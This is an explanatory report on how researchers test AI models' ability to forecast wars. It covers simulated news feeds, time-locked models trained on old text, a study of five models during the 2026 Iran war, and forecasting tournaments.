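Hindcast tests each forecast at one fixed date, while *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) lets time pass during the test. Models start on December 24, 2025, with about 7.1 million news articles, and receive about 244,000 more as the simulation moves day by day to late March 2026. They can revise their forecasts each day and learn the answer to each question once it resolves. The search tool relies on a language model that finished training in mid-2025, so it can't rank articles by what happened afterwards.

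This is closer to how a military staff would follow a crisis, and 78 of the 330 questions concern conflict and war. The models must name the outcome themselves, such as who will become prime minister of Nepal. GPT-5.5 did best of the five models, and its top choice was right on 25% of questions. Several models scored below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect and making no forecast earns 0.

New information clearly helped, since GPT-5.5's accuracy was only 17.9% when no new articles arrived during the simulation. But it also seemed to hold on to its earlier forecasts. When Goel and colleagues asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer was due, it got 31.2% right.

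These figures also depend on the choice of questions. The researchers started with more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles, generated questions about events that had already happened, and kept 330. They removed questions that models could answer confidently using only material from before July 2025, so the set favours unexpected events. They also removed questions that models still got wrong with full web access in April 2026, because the recorded answer might be mistaken. This may also have removed some obscure events. Because the questions come from news reports, the set probably includes few crises that came to nothing.

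### Waiting for the outcome

Asking a question before the outcome exists closes all three routes. The tester can't choose the question for its answer, no web page can report the outcome, and no model can have trained on it. Later events can't affect how the search engine ranks pages, either. So the tester doesn't have to trust a stated cutoff or another model's screening.

Live tests are slow. A question about the first battle with a new weapon may never resolve, or it may take years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Systems tested at different times also face different questions, so their scores are hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model's live score on ordinary questions may be weak evidence of how well it would answer unusual ones.

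A backtest doesn't require waiting for events to happen, but it can only cover recent ones. Developers have been setting training cutoffs closer to release dates and replacing models sooner, which leaves fewer months of events that a current model hasn't read about. FutureSearch considers a few months workable, and says that going back a year or more would mean using an older and much weaker model. A period of only a few months will rarely include a new kind of war.

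The saved searches in ForecastGym combine some advantages of both methods. Over two weeks in September 2026, Tao and colleagues recorded what four search services returned for 150 open questions, repeating the searches every two days. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results to several models. Every model gets the same evidence, and anyone can repeat the test. The best of the four models they ranked scored 0.217, compared with 0.176 for market prices. But a model can use only what the planned searches found, and the record loses its value once new models have trained on the outcomes. Someone also has to start recording before the event, which for a war means before the first attack.

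A news archive collected continuously, regardless of the questions, avoids that last problem. Wang and colleagues use one, so they can write questions afterwards for any date it covers. To limit hindsight, they use calendars, earlier news and open prediction markets to find events that people were already expecting on that date, although they wrote some questions in their first release with the outcomes visible. Their method works well for an election or a central bank's decision, but it won't find a war that nobody expected, and a tester who adds that war later is choosing it because it happened. Live tests have the same limit, since somebody has to think of the war before it starts.

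## What can a model trained only on old text foresee?

Researchers can test whether a model can predict a new kind of war by using a *time-locked model*, which they train from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. This avoids waiting, possibly for years, for a new kind of war, and it avoids testing a model on past wars it can't unlearn. If the training text stops in 1930, it covers Verdun and the Dardanelles but not radar, carrier battles or the atomic bomb. The Second World War would be a new kind of war for that model, and testers can check its predictions against what happened.

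### Keeping the future out

Li and colleagues found in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that telling a model to forget what it knows works only partly. An archive like the one Ye and colleagues built for Hindcast controls only what a model reads during the test. A time-locked model was never trained on later text, and Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DATEDGPT* that nobody can add this property to a model that already has been.

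Talkie, one of the largest models trained only on old text, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its developers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published up to then.

Old text is scarce, and somebody has to scan it before a model can be trained on it. The usual software for turning scans into text makes many mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts that the model is not supposed to learn.

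A modern twin of Talkie, trained on web pages with the same design and the same amount of computation, helps measure how much ability a model loses by training only on old text. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Dropping questions that would have made no sense in 1930 removed about half of the overall gap.

Today's leading models are much further ahead. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930, the century that Talkie should know best. On knowledge and reasoning, Talkie's chat version scored 22.6 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. If Talkie failed to foresee the Second World War, it could be because Talkie is a weak model, not because the war was unforeseeable in 1930. Comparing it with a modern model wouldn't settle this. *Time Machine Experiments*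 (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that no available model differs from a time-locked one only in its cutoff. Even the modern twin learned from web pages instead of old print.

Some later information also reaches the model. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Misdated documents and old books with modern introductions can cause such leaks. The developers also used two Claude models to train Talkie to hold a conversation, which they acknowledge gave its behavior some modern traits. If Talkie correctly predicted the Second World War, we couldn't be sure that it wasn't repeating leaked information.

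### Measuring surprise

The developers have made one early attempt to measure how Talkie anticipates the future. They used *surprisal*, which measures how unlikely a model found a piece of text. If the model gave a word probability p, the word's surprisal in bits is

surprisal = −log₂ p.

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has three bits. Adding up the bits for every word and dividing by the text's length in bytes (one for each ordinary letter or space) makes long and short texts comparable. The table uses invented probabilities for a model trained only on text up to 1930, when "drone" usually meant a male bee or an idle person.

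| Text (16 bytes) | First word | Second word | Third word | Total | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet sailed | 1/8, 3 bits | 1/256, 8 bits | 1/32, 5 bits | 16 bits | 1.0 |
| The drone sailed | 1/8, 3 bits | 1/65,536, 16 bits | 1/32, 5 bits | 24 bits | 1.5 |

Levine and colleagues calculated this score for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged it by decade. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, was highest for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

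Surprisal is not a forecast, so this result does not show that the model has foresight that fades after a few decades. A forecaster asked whether Germany will invade Poland by 1940 has to divide 100% between yes and no, while the surprisal of "Germany invades Poland" concerns one wording of one outcome. A model that assigns this sentence low surprisal may assign "Poland invades Germany" equally low surprisal. Comparing the two would be more informative, since they use the same words, but the developers scored each description by itself. Their list also includes only events that happened, so a model that assigned low surprisal to every imaginable war would do well on it.

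New words also raise the score, even when no new event is involved. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, whose line of work inspired the Talkie test, describe language as a process in which new words appear, meanings shift and stories move on. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured the effect of vocabulary with small models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. He put older and newer words into matched sentences, and his largest model scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the newer words. Modern Polish models showed no such gap.

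Talkie's total rise is much smaller than that. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones. A modest number of new words and names could account for much of the difference. The scored text also included the year of each event, and a model from 1930 would probably assign a low probability to "1964" whatever happened that year.

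Vocabulary probably doesn't explain everything, though. Luo and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model whose training text ends in 2023. Its score stayed fairly flat over the three centuries its training text covered, but rose from 0.86 to 1.21 for the 38 events after its cutoff, about the same proportional rise as Talkie's. English hardly changed in those two years. More likely, the score rose because Llama's training text described the earlier events, perhaps in the same Wikipedia timelines, but not the later ones. With only 38 events this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the rise in surprise mostly marks where a model's training text ends.

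### How much does style matter?

Chronologic shows how strongly writing style can affect scores based on probability. In one version of the test, Underwood and colleagues checked whether a model gave the authentic answer from an old text a higher probability than answers that were wrong or written in a later style. On questions that asked for a missing phrase or sentence, the modern model Qwen 2.5 7B was right only 8.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The answers were long enough for style to decide the result, and the model gave modern prose higher probabilities.

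Further training on old texts raised its accuracy on these questions to 36.2%, while its accuracy on knowledge and reasoning fell from 37.0% to 34.4%. So it had learned how people used to write without getting better at the facts. Talkie's basic version, without chat training, did best on the missing text, at 39.5%. But when models had to write the missing text themselves, Talkie's chat version scored 6.3 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0.

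Style may matter less in the "On This Day" test, because its descriptions of old events are presumably in modern English too. It would matter a great deal if someone gave a time-locked model a modern military briefing. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, their time-locked model's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Testers should probably use the English of 1913 when they ask a 1913 model about submarines.

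### Checking for leaked knowledge

Luo and colleagues' model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. The text ends just before the First World War, whose length and scale surprised many people. Anyone using the model to test foresight first needs to know whether its training data contains anything about that war.

A model's low surprise at a single event proves little, so Luo and colleagues also described events from their list and asked the model directly what each one was and when it happened. They removed descriptions that contained a year and kept the 1,744 questions that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could answer. A correct answer had to give the right year and add some accurate detail. Such an answer shows knowledge if the event came before the cutoff and suggests a leak if it came after.

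| Model | Last year of training text | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model trained on texts from London, seems to have no later text in its training data. But it couldn't answer any questions about the events that data should have covered, so it would have failed the questions about later events even if a lot of later text had leaked in. Failing those questions is evidence against leaks only if the model can recall earlier events.

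The same problem affects TypewriterLM to a lesser degree. Its 0.1% is one correct answer out of 1,168. If it answers correctly about leaked events as often as about ordinary ones (roughly 6.2% of the time), that one answer suggests that its training text covers about 16 of the later events. The true number could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than ordinary ones. Talkie's 0.0% doesn't rule out leaks either, since its developers had already found that it had learned about the Second World War.

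Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of post-1913 text to long-running publications. Library records sometimes date a whole series by its first volume, so a filter meant to remove everything after 1913 can miss a volume published decades later. TypewriterLM probably learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version apparently learned of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789. Naval yearbooks and army journals also run for decades, so a model could easily learn how a war ended from a similar leak.

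### Measuring the benefit of hindsight

Yan and colleagues trained DatedGPT, a set of twelve separate models whose training text ends in successive years from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters, and training it on about 100 billion tokens took about 2,000 hours on a powerful chip.

A series like this lets researchers compare two models that differ mainly in how much of the future they have seen. Yan and colleagues took 61,290 news headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024 and had the models rate each one as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. A model whose text ended the year before gave the first rating, and the 2024 model gave the second. They then split the second rating into two parts:

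later rating = earlier rating + (later rating − earlier rating).

If the 2017 model rates a 2018 headline announcing a merger as good and the 2024 model rates it as bad, the later rating minus the earlier one is −2. If share prices tend to fall in such cases, the later model has useful information that the earlier one lacked. Controlling for the earlier rating, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference was associated with a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher. Yan and colleagues interpret this as the benefit of hindsight. Gao and colleagues' date question, by contrast, estimates what a single model remembers.

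Some of that benefit could appear without any hindsight. Two people who make different mistakes reading the same headline can know more together than either does alone, even if neither has seen the future. Yan and colleagues could measure this effect by comparing the 2013 and 2014 models on headlines from 2020, which neither has seen. In a simpler comparison that avoids the problem, an increase of one standard deviation in the earlier models' ratings went with a return 0.283 points higher, compared with 0.330 points for the 2024 model, or about 17% more. The 2024 model may also be slightly better at reading headlines, since it does a little better than the 2013 model on general language tests. Yan and colleagues doubt that better training data explains the gain, because another family of yearly models performed steadily from year to year.

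The earlier ratings were still useful, so a small model can have some predictive skill about events it has never seen. But judging whether a headline is good news for a company is a familiar task, and none of the headlines required the model to imagine a new way of fighting.

Results were less encouraging for another family of yearly models. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested whether they could name American presidents and major events. The models correctly named 76 of 80 major events from before their cutoffs, but no president or event from after them. The paper counts this as a success because the test was meant to detect whether later information had leaked into the training data. As a forecasting result it is a failure, though the test was a harsh measure of foresight, since the models had to produce the right name and got no credit for assigning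 it a high probability.

### Has anyone asked these models about wars?

Nobody seems to have published a scored test of how well time-locked models forecast wars, so for now the only evidence is individual conversations with them. Levine and colleagues plan to develop better tests of forecasting, and Luo and colleagues mention forecasting "future" events as a possible use for such models.

In one of them, described in The Decoder's article on Talkie, the model answered that there would be no second world war because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It added that a conflict could still break out, perhaps between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia, and both pairs did go to war. But Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* reports that Talkie told another user there would be a world war in 1936 and that the sun would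 have stopped shining by 1999.

Anyone could pick whichever answer supports their view of the model. A fairer test would ask the same question hundreds of times, turn the answers into a probability, and do the same for wars that never happened, such as one between Britain and the United States. Even then, there may be too few wars to learn much. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) looked for a benefit from hindsight in 150 estimates of economic growth covering 50 quarters. Its test could reliably detect only effects that changed the typical error by at least 9% to 13%, and every estimated effect was smaller. Very few wars since 1930 introduced a new way of fighting, so a similar test on them could detect only a much larger effect.

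## How did models do on a war that began after their training ended?

A war that begins soon after a model's training ends lets researchers test today's strongest models instead of weaker time-locked ones. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the first week of the war. The paper is dated March 18, when the fighting was still going on.

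### Eleven moments and 42 questions

The researchers chose 11 moments between February 27, the eve of the attack, and March 6, when Iran apologized to its neighbors. Each moment had three to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether Iran would retaliate or whether gas prices would rise. To choose the moments and questions, the researchers reviewed the news and interviewed five people in the Middle East about what they remembered most vividly and what they had wondered about at the time. Most of the 42 questions are about whether the war would spread and how it would affect energy supplies, and none are about who would win a battle or how well a new weapon would work.

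The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each question, they received up to about 120,000 tokens of news published before that moment, with the latest articles first. They had to analyze the situation and end with a probability. Each model answered each question once, and two researchers read all the answers and recorded the probabilities.

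If a model gave an event probability p, its score was

1 − |p − y|,

where y is 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing and 0 if it had not. Higher is better, unlike with the Brier score. The average was 0.72. By theme, it was 0.79 for economic effects, 0.74 for the outbreak of the war, and 0.67 both for the crossing of thresholds (such as more countries joining in) and for political signaling. The lowest average for a single moment was 0.55, on March 3, when the war had drawn in nine countries and Israel had launched ground operations in Lebanon. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that models are more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors.

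### How good is 0.72?

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything always scores 0.50 on this measure. But the measure also rewards overconfidence. If the real chance of an event is q, the score to expect from a forecast of p is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1).

Whenever q is above one half, the expected score rises with p. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.58 if they report 70% and 0.70 if they report 100%. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the scores, and they present them as a supplement to their reading of the models' reasoning.

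Someone who knew nothing about Iran could therefore answer "certain" every time and score the share of questions whose answer was yes. In *War Forecast Bench*, the dataset published with the paper, the answer was yes for 28 of the 42 questions, so this strategy would have scored 0.67. That is higher than GPT-5.4's 0.63 and not far below the models' average.

The Brier score is a fairer measure, calculated here by subtracting the paper's score for each question from 1 and squaring the result. The five models average 0.129 (lower is better), from 0.112 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.168 for GPT-5.4. Always answering 100% would score 0.333, always answering 50% would score 0.25, and always answering two thirds, the actual share of yes answers, would score 0.222. Every model does better than all three. On average, the models gave a probability of 79% to events that happened and 42% to events that didn't,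 so they could tell the two apart to a useful degree.

The comparison between themes changes more. The last column of the table shows the Brier score a forecaster would get by knowing each theme's share of yes answers in advance and giving that share as the forecast for every question in the theme.

| Theme | Yes answers | Models' score | Score for always saying "certain" | Models' Brier score | Brier score of the base rate |
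|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 9 of 13 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.091 | 0.213 |
| Thresholds | 8 of 13 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.180 | 0.237 |
| Economic effects | 8 of 9 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.086 | 0.099 |
| Political signaling | 3 of 7 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.160 | 0.245 |
| All | 28 of 42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.129 | 0.222 |

The models scored highest on economic effects, where the answer to nearly every question was yes. Some of these questions were ones hardly anyone would get wrong, such as whether attacks on oil tankers and a refinery could make oil prices volatile. The models did only slightly better than the base rate on economic effects, but much better than it on the outbreak of the war and on political signaling. Nine economic questions are too few to show that models are bad at wartime economics, but the results don't support the claim that they are especially good at it either.

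In one respect, the base rate is too strict a comparison, because nobody could have known it in advance. FutureSearch reports that only 27.3% of the questions in one of its forecasting datasets resolved yes. Someone who had applied that rate to the war questions would have a Brier score of 0.377, far worse than any of the models. The study doesn't include forecasts from people or prices from prediction markets, which would have been more useful comparisons. It also can't show how much luck was involved, since all 42 questions concern one war and a single surprise could have changed many answers at once.

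### What would have counted as a yes?

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may come from vague questions. One question was, "Could the United States deploy ground forces if the conflict escalates further?" The models gave this a probability between 30% and 45%, and the answer key lists yes. But the question doesn't specify how many troops would count, where they would have to go or by when, so it is hard to say what would have made the answer no.

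A mismatch in translation may explain part of the low score on March 3. *War Forecast Bench* gives each question in Chinese and English. In English, one question is whether multiple countries could start ground operations, while in Chinese it is roughly whether the countries would all end up invading one another. The benchmark's answer is "no", which fits the Chinese version better. Israel was already fighting on the ground in Lebanon, so one more country starting ground operations would arguably have made the English version true. Four of the five models put the probability of "yes" between 62% and 75%.

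A question about nuclear weapons also has two versions. In the paper, the question is whether anyone could use them in the conflict, but the dataset's English version also counts nuclear-related threats, and its answer is yes. If the models were given the paper's version, the right answer was no, and the key should have 27 yes answers instead of 28. The models' Brier scores would stay the same, because they depend only on the size of each error. The simple forecasters would do slightly worse, with 0.357 instead of 0.333 for always answering "certain" and 0.230 instead of 0.222 for the overall base rate.

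Other answers depend on when the question is judged. The question of whether Iran would begin pursuing a ceasefire counted as a no in mid-March, but the two sides agreed to one on April 8. Li, Li and Zhou gave every question at least a week to resolve and warn that a longer or shorter period could change some answers.

### Did the models follow precedent?

Iran's previous war was a misleading precedent for the models. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran. Iran responded to the American strikes by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, after giving advance warning. The war lasted 12 days. A forecaster relying on that precedent would have predicted another short and fairly contained war.

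Some models explicitly rejected this comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called it a "template" problem and argued that Iran no longer feared total war because it had survived the first attack. Gemini made a similar argument. Li, Li and Zhou describe this as overcoming historical bias.

The reasoning was good, but the models didn't come up with all of it. In its full answer to one question, Claude attributes the idea about Iran's fear of total war to an analysis it had been given from Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine. Recognizing a good argument among many news articles is useful, but analysts had already been comparing the two crises for weeks. A war fought in a new way might start before anyone has written the right argument for a model to find.

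The reasoning also had little visible effect on the forecasts. Claude put the chance that the strikes would grow into a broader campaign at 65%, while the other models put it between 65% and 85%. Kimi K2.5 cited the same precedent as evidence that Iran would retaliate, since Iran had struck back in 2025 even when it was weak. It put the chance of retaliation at 85% to 90%, close to Claude's 95%, although the two models had drawn almost opposite lessons from the same event.

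### Where the reasoning helped and where it didn't

Qwen predicted that Iran's government, fighting for survival, would disrupt the Strait of Hormuz even though Iran depends on it for its own exports. Claude identified another risk, that insurers could effectively close the strait by canceling ships' policies, even if most ships got through safely. Iran did effectively close the strait.

GPT-5.4 was more cautious. In an answer about retaliation, it judged full closure of the strait less likely because of the economic cost to Iran, an argument that was plausible but wrong in this case. When asked on February 28 whether Iran could try to disrupt shipping there, Qwen gave 100%, while the paper's averages imply that GPT-5.4 gave 35%.

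The models' answers were usually right about how institutions work, including that NATO needs agreement among its members and that an attack on a non-member doesn't trigger its defense clause. But Gemini put the chance of direct British involvement at 65%, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it, while Claude put it at 18%, on the grounds that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf.

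All five models did badly on whether Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to develop nuclear weapons. They gave probabilities between 66% and 95%, and the answer was no. Claude's score implies a forecast of 66%, much higher than a reader would expect from its explanation, which said a formal withdrawal was unlikely because it would invite immediate escalation. Claude may have been counting informal breaches too.

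The forecasts from the eve of the war are also hard to reconcile with each other. GPT-5.4 gave 75% to American strikes on Iran and 60% to the United States putting sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. For both Qwen and Gemini, the two probabilities added up to 140%. Both events could happen if diplomacy came first and failed later, but the answer key treats them as opposites. The models answered each question separately, so they could not check one answer against the other. A military staff could catch this kind of error by asking for both probabilities together.

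### A successor three days early

Li, Li and Zhou describe their test as one of the most leakage-resistant currently possible. They say the war began after the models' training cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have learned the outcomes in training. But the outcomes could still leak to the models in other ways.

The wording of the questions reveals some events. On the eve of the attack, one question asked whether "the announcement of Operation Epic Fury" signaled a broader conflict. Articles written before the American order could hardly have named the operation, and the name is a strong hint that military action was coming. The hint doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the models gave that question 85% on average and gave 81% to one about American strikes that didn't mention the operation. The researchers also picked the 11 moments after seeing which events became turning points.

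A more serious leak appears in an answer the paper prints in full. The question, set at 06:15 UTC on February 28, was whether Iran would retaliate for the Israeli and American strikes. Claude answered that Iran had already fired missiles at US bases in Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Jordan, and cited Fox News. It also wrote that Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader after an Israeli strike killed his father. The study's timeline puts his appointment on March 3.

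The other four models were supposed to have the same articles, but their answers described American strikes as still only possible. Qwen's output called its articles "simulated future news from 2026", then included a reminder to treat them as real.

The most likely cause is an updated web page, a problem that El Lahib and colleagues measured in date-limited searches. The researchers selected articles by publication date but fetched the text of many from the live page, and Fox News may have updated one of its pages after the attack. This would also explain why only Claude mentioned these events, since one short passage among hundreds of articles is easy to miss. *War Forecast Bench* includes the articles and their dates, so anyone could check whether early ones name the successor.

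The leak probably didn't raise Claude's overall score by much. Claude gave retaliation a 95% chance, only slightly above the other models' 80% to 90%. When asked whether Gulf states could become direct targets, it gave 80%, a lower probability than three of the other four models gave, even though its answer on retaliation had listed strikes on several of those states.

The leak does more damage to the paper's account of the models' reasoning. For the next moment, 25 minutes later, the paper quotes Claude on the pressures facing Mojtaba Khamenei as the new leader, and treats this as a sign that models understand how a succession crisis can lead to escalation. The argument may be sound, but Claude was explaining an appointment that was still three days away, so the passage doesn't show it reasoning under the uncertainty of that morning.

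### When would the fighting end?

At each moment, the researchers also asked the models how the conflict would most likely wind down and how long that would take. They summarized the answers for three periods but didn't score them.

| Model | February 27–28 | March 1–3 | March 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Some easing in 1–4 weeks, interim agreement in 1–3 months | Informal pause in 1–3 weeks, fragile stability in 1–3 months | First real easing in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
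| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | Pause from exhaustion in 3–8 weeks, early talks in 3–6 months | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
| Gemini | Decisive period of 2–4 weeks, transfer of power in 1–3 months | End of intense combat in 4–8 weeks | Intense pressure for 4–8 weeks, end of hostilities in 3–6 months |
| Qwen and Kimi | Easing and political transition in 2–6 weeks | Pause in 4–8 weeks | Easing in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

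The ceasefire of April 8 came 39 days after the first strikes and 33 days after March 6. Most of the ranges forecast in early March for a first pause included April 8. GPT-5.4 predicted an earlier pause, but its last forecast missed by only a few days. This was a good result, much better than assuming the war would last 12 days like the previous one.

The truce didn't end the war. In late May, negotiators reached a tentative deal to extend it by 60 days, less than a day after Kuwait intercepted missiles from Iran, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iranian negotiators reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire*. The two presidents then signed a memorandum to end hostilities and fully reopen the strait, according to Gungor's *US envoys had 'positive' discussions in Qatar on Iran* (2026). But both sides had already exchanged strikes for several days in late June before agreeing to stop,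 according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026).

The fighting resumed in July. By July 11, the United States was bombing Iran in response to an attack on a civilian ship, and Iran had declared the strait closed again, according to the Associated Press' *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) describes further Iranian attacks on American assets in the region. Gemini's forecast that hostilities would end three to six months after March 6 was therefore wrong.

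On December 4, more than nine months after the war began, Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. It also reports that the American blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels and that a British naval monitoring center had counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November. The predictions of a frozen conflict come closest to this, but the conflict is not fully frozen, because ships are still catching fire.

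The models predicted the first truce fairly well, but their forecasts of what would follow were mostly too optimistic. GPT-5.4 predicted "fragile stability" within one to three months. There was a truce for most of that time, but it collapsed in July. By March 6, the models generally predicted that a lasting political settlement would take several months to years, which is right so far but rules out very little.

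These forecasts are also too vague to score. "Easing" could describe a quiet week or a peace treaty, and the summaries don't give probabilities for the ranges. Even "ceasefire" is ambiguous. On November 30, Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026) still referred to a "fragile ceasefire", in a month with at least 17 attacks on ships. A better test would have asked on March 6 for the probability that both governments would announce a ceasefire by the end of April, and the probability that neither would then attack the other for 60 days. They did announce a ceasefire by then, but American aircraft struck Iran on May 7, before the 60 days were over.

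The models were also asked whether the conflict would become a global war. None predicted a direct war between the major nuclear powers, and no such war has happened. As the war spread, though, they began to describe it as a "globalized regional war" because of its effects on trade and energy. Changing the definition like this lets a forecaster claim to be right whether or not the war spreads further.

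### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a follow-up that scores newer models on the same war. Many of them can't be tested fairly on it, because their training text may include the outcomes. But anyone can still regrade the archived answers of the original five models with clearer rules or a later deadline.

*Polyscene* (2026) compares a set of scenarios with the wars of 2022 to 2025. The set has five pairs of countries at war. Three of those pairs did fight (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and two did not (Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States). None of the pairs at peace in the set went to war.

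This would be impressive if the scenarios dated from before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Even then, the scenarios would mainly identify countries with long-standing hostilities. The three wars also overlapped in time, but the set of scenarios includes only one of the three overlaps. A planner would want to know about all three, since a country already fighting one war may have few missiles left for another.

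## Does success in forecasting tournaments carry over to unprecedented wars?

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence that AI systems can predict real events. Their questions are about things that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak, and many tournaments compare AI systems with skilled people, which the study of the Iran war didn't do. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems did about as well as the best human forecasters. But few of the questions resemble the one about the navy and the drones.

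### Three contests

The Metaculus Cup is the forecasting site's most popular tournament for people, according to Metaculus (2026). Bots, which here are programs that forecast with language models, may enter but can't win prizes. Entrants get new questions every week, and those whose forecasts are closest to the truth for longest earn the most points. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the summer 2026 season. The winning bot, which was the first AI system to win the Cup, took Jeffrey Liang less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars to build. However, the Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

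Metaculus also runs FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. It combines the professionals' answers into one team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and does the same for ten leading bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros),

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 50%, the bots score about +18.

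*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average score of −0.26 for the bot team against the professional team, roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 59.8% and giving it 60%. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20.03, roughly 49% against 60%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 93.5% of the time, so the latest result was a statistical tie. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

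The third contest, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in earlier tournaments. Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are templates filled in from databases on subjects such as share prices and violent incidents. The score is a Brier score adjusted for each question's difficulty. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, by the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

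But the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare scores on different questions and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing constantly improving systems with forecasts people made two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. FutureEval avoids the problem because both teams answer the same questions in the same season.

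### How did the systems do on war?

The organizers' reports don't give separate scores for questions about war. Metaculus breaks down its spring 2026 results by question format, and the Forecasting Research Institute separates database questions from market questions.

In the tally that Paleka and colleagues reprint, most of the database questions concern armed conflict. AI systems matched superforecasters on database questions in May 2026, before matching them overall. The institute notes that such questions suit language models, which can look up a lot of data and establish base rates. Good scores on them suggest that an AI system can follow a war already under way, but give little evidence of whether it can predict one that hasn't started.

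Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, makes the same distinction in The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*. He says his team finds three public models useful, but only once a conflict has begun. He considers all models unreliable at predicting the start of a new one. The two models he names rely on statistics about past conflicts, so his judgment may not apply to the newest AI forecasters.

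Li, Li and Cong report separate scores for geopolitics, from 34 questions that the models answered without news. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.229 (lower is better), although the two did about equally well across all subjects. The sample is too small to show which model is better at forecasting geopolitics, because about five confident mistakes would be enough to produce the gap, and misjudging a single crisis could cause all five.

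### Why the skill might carry over

Every question in a live tournament is new, so bots cannot look up the answer. For example, one question in the summer Cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the MV Hondius. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events.

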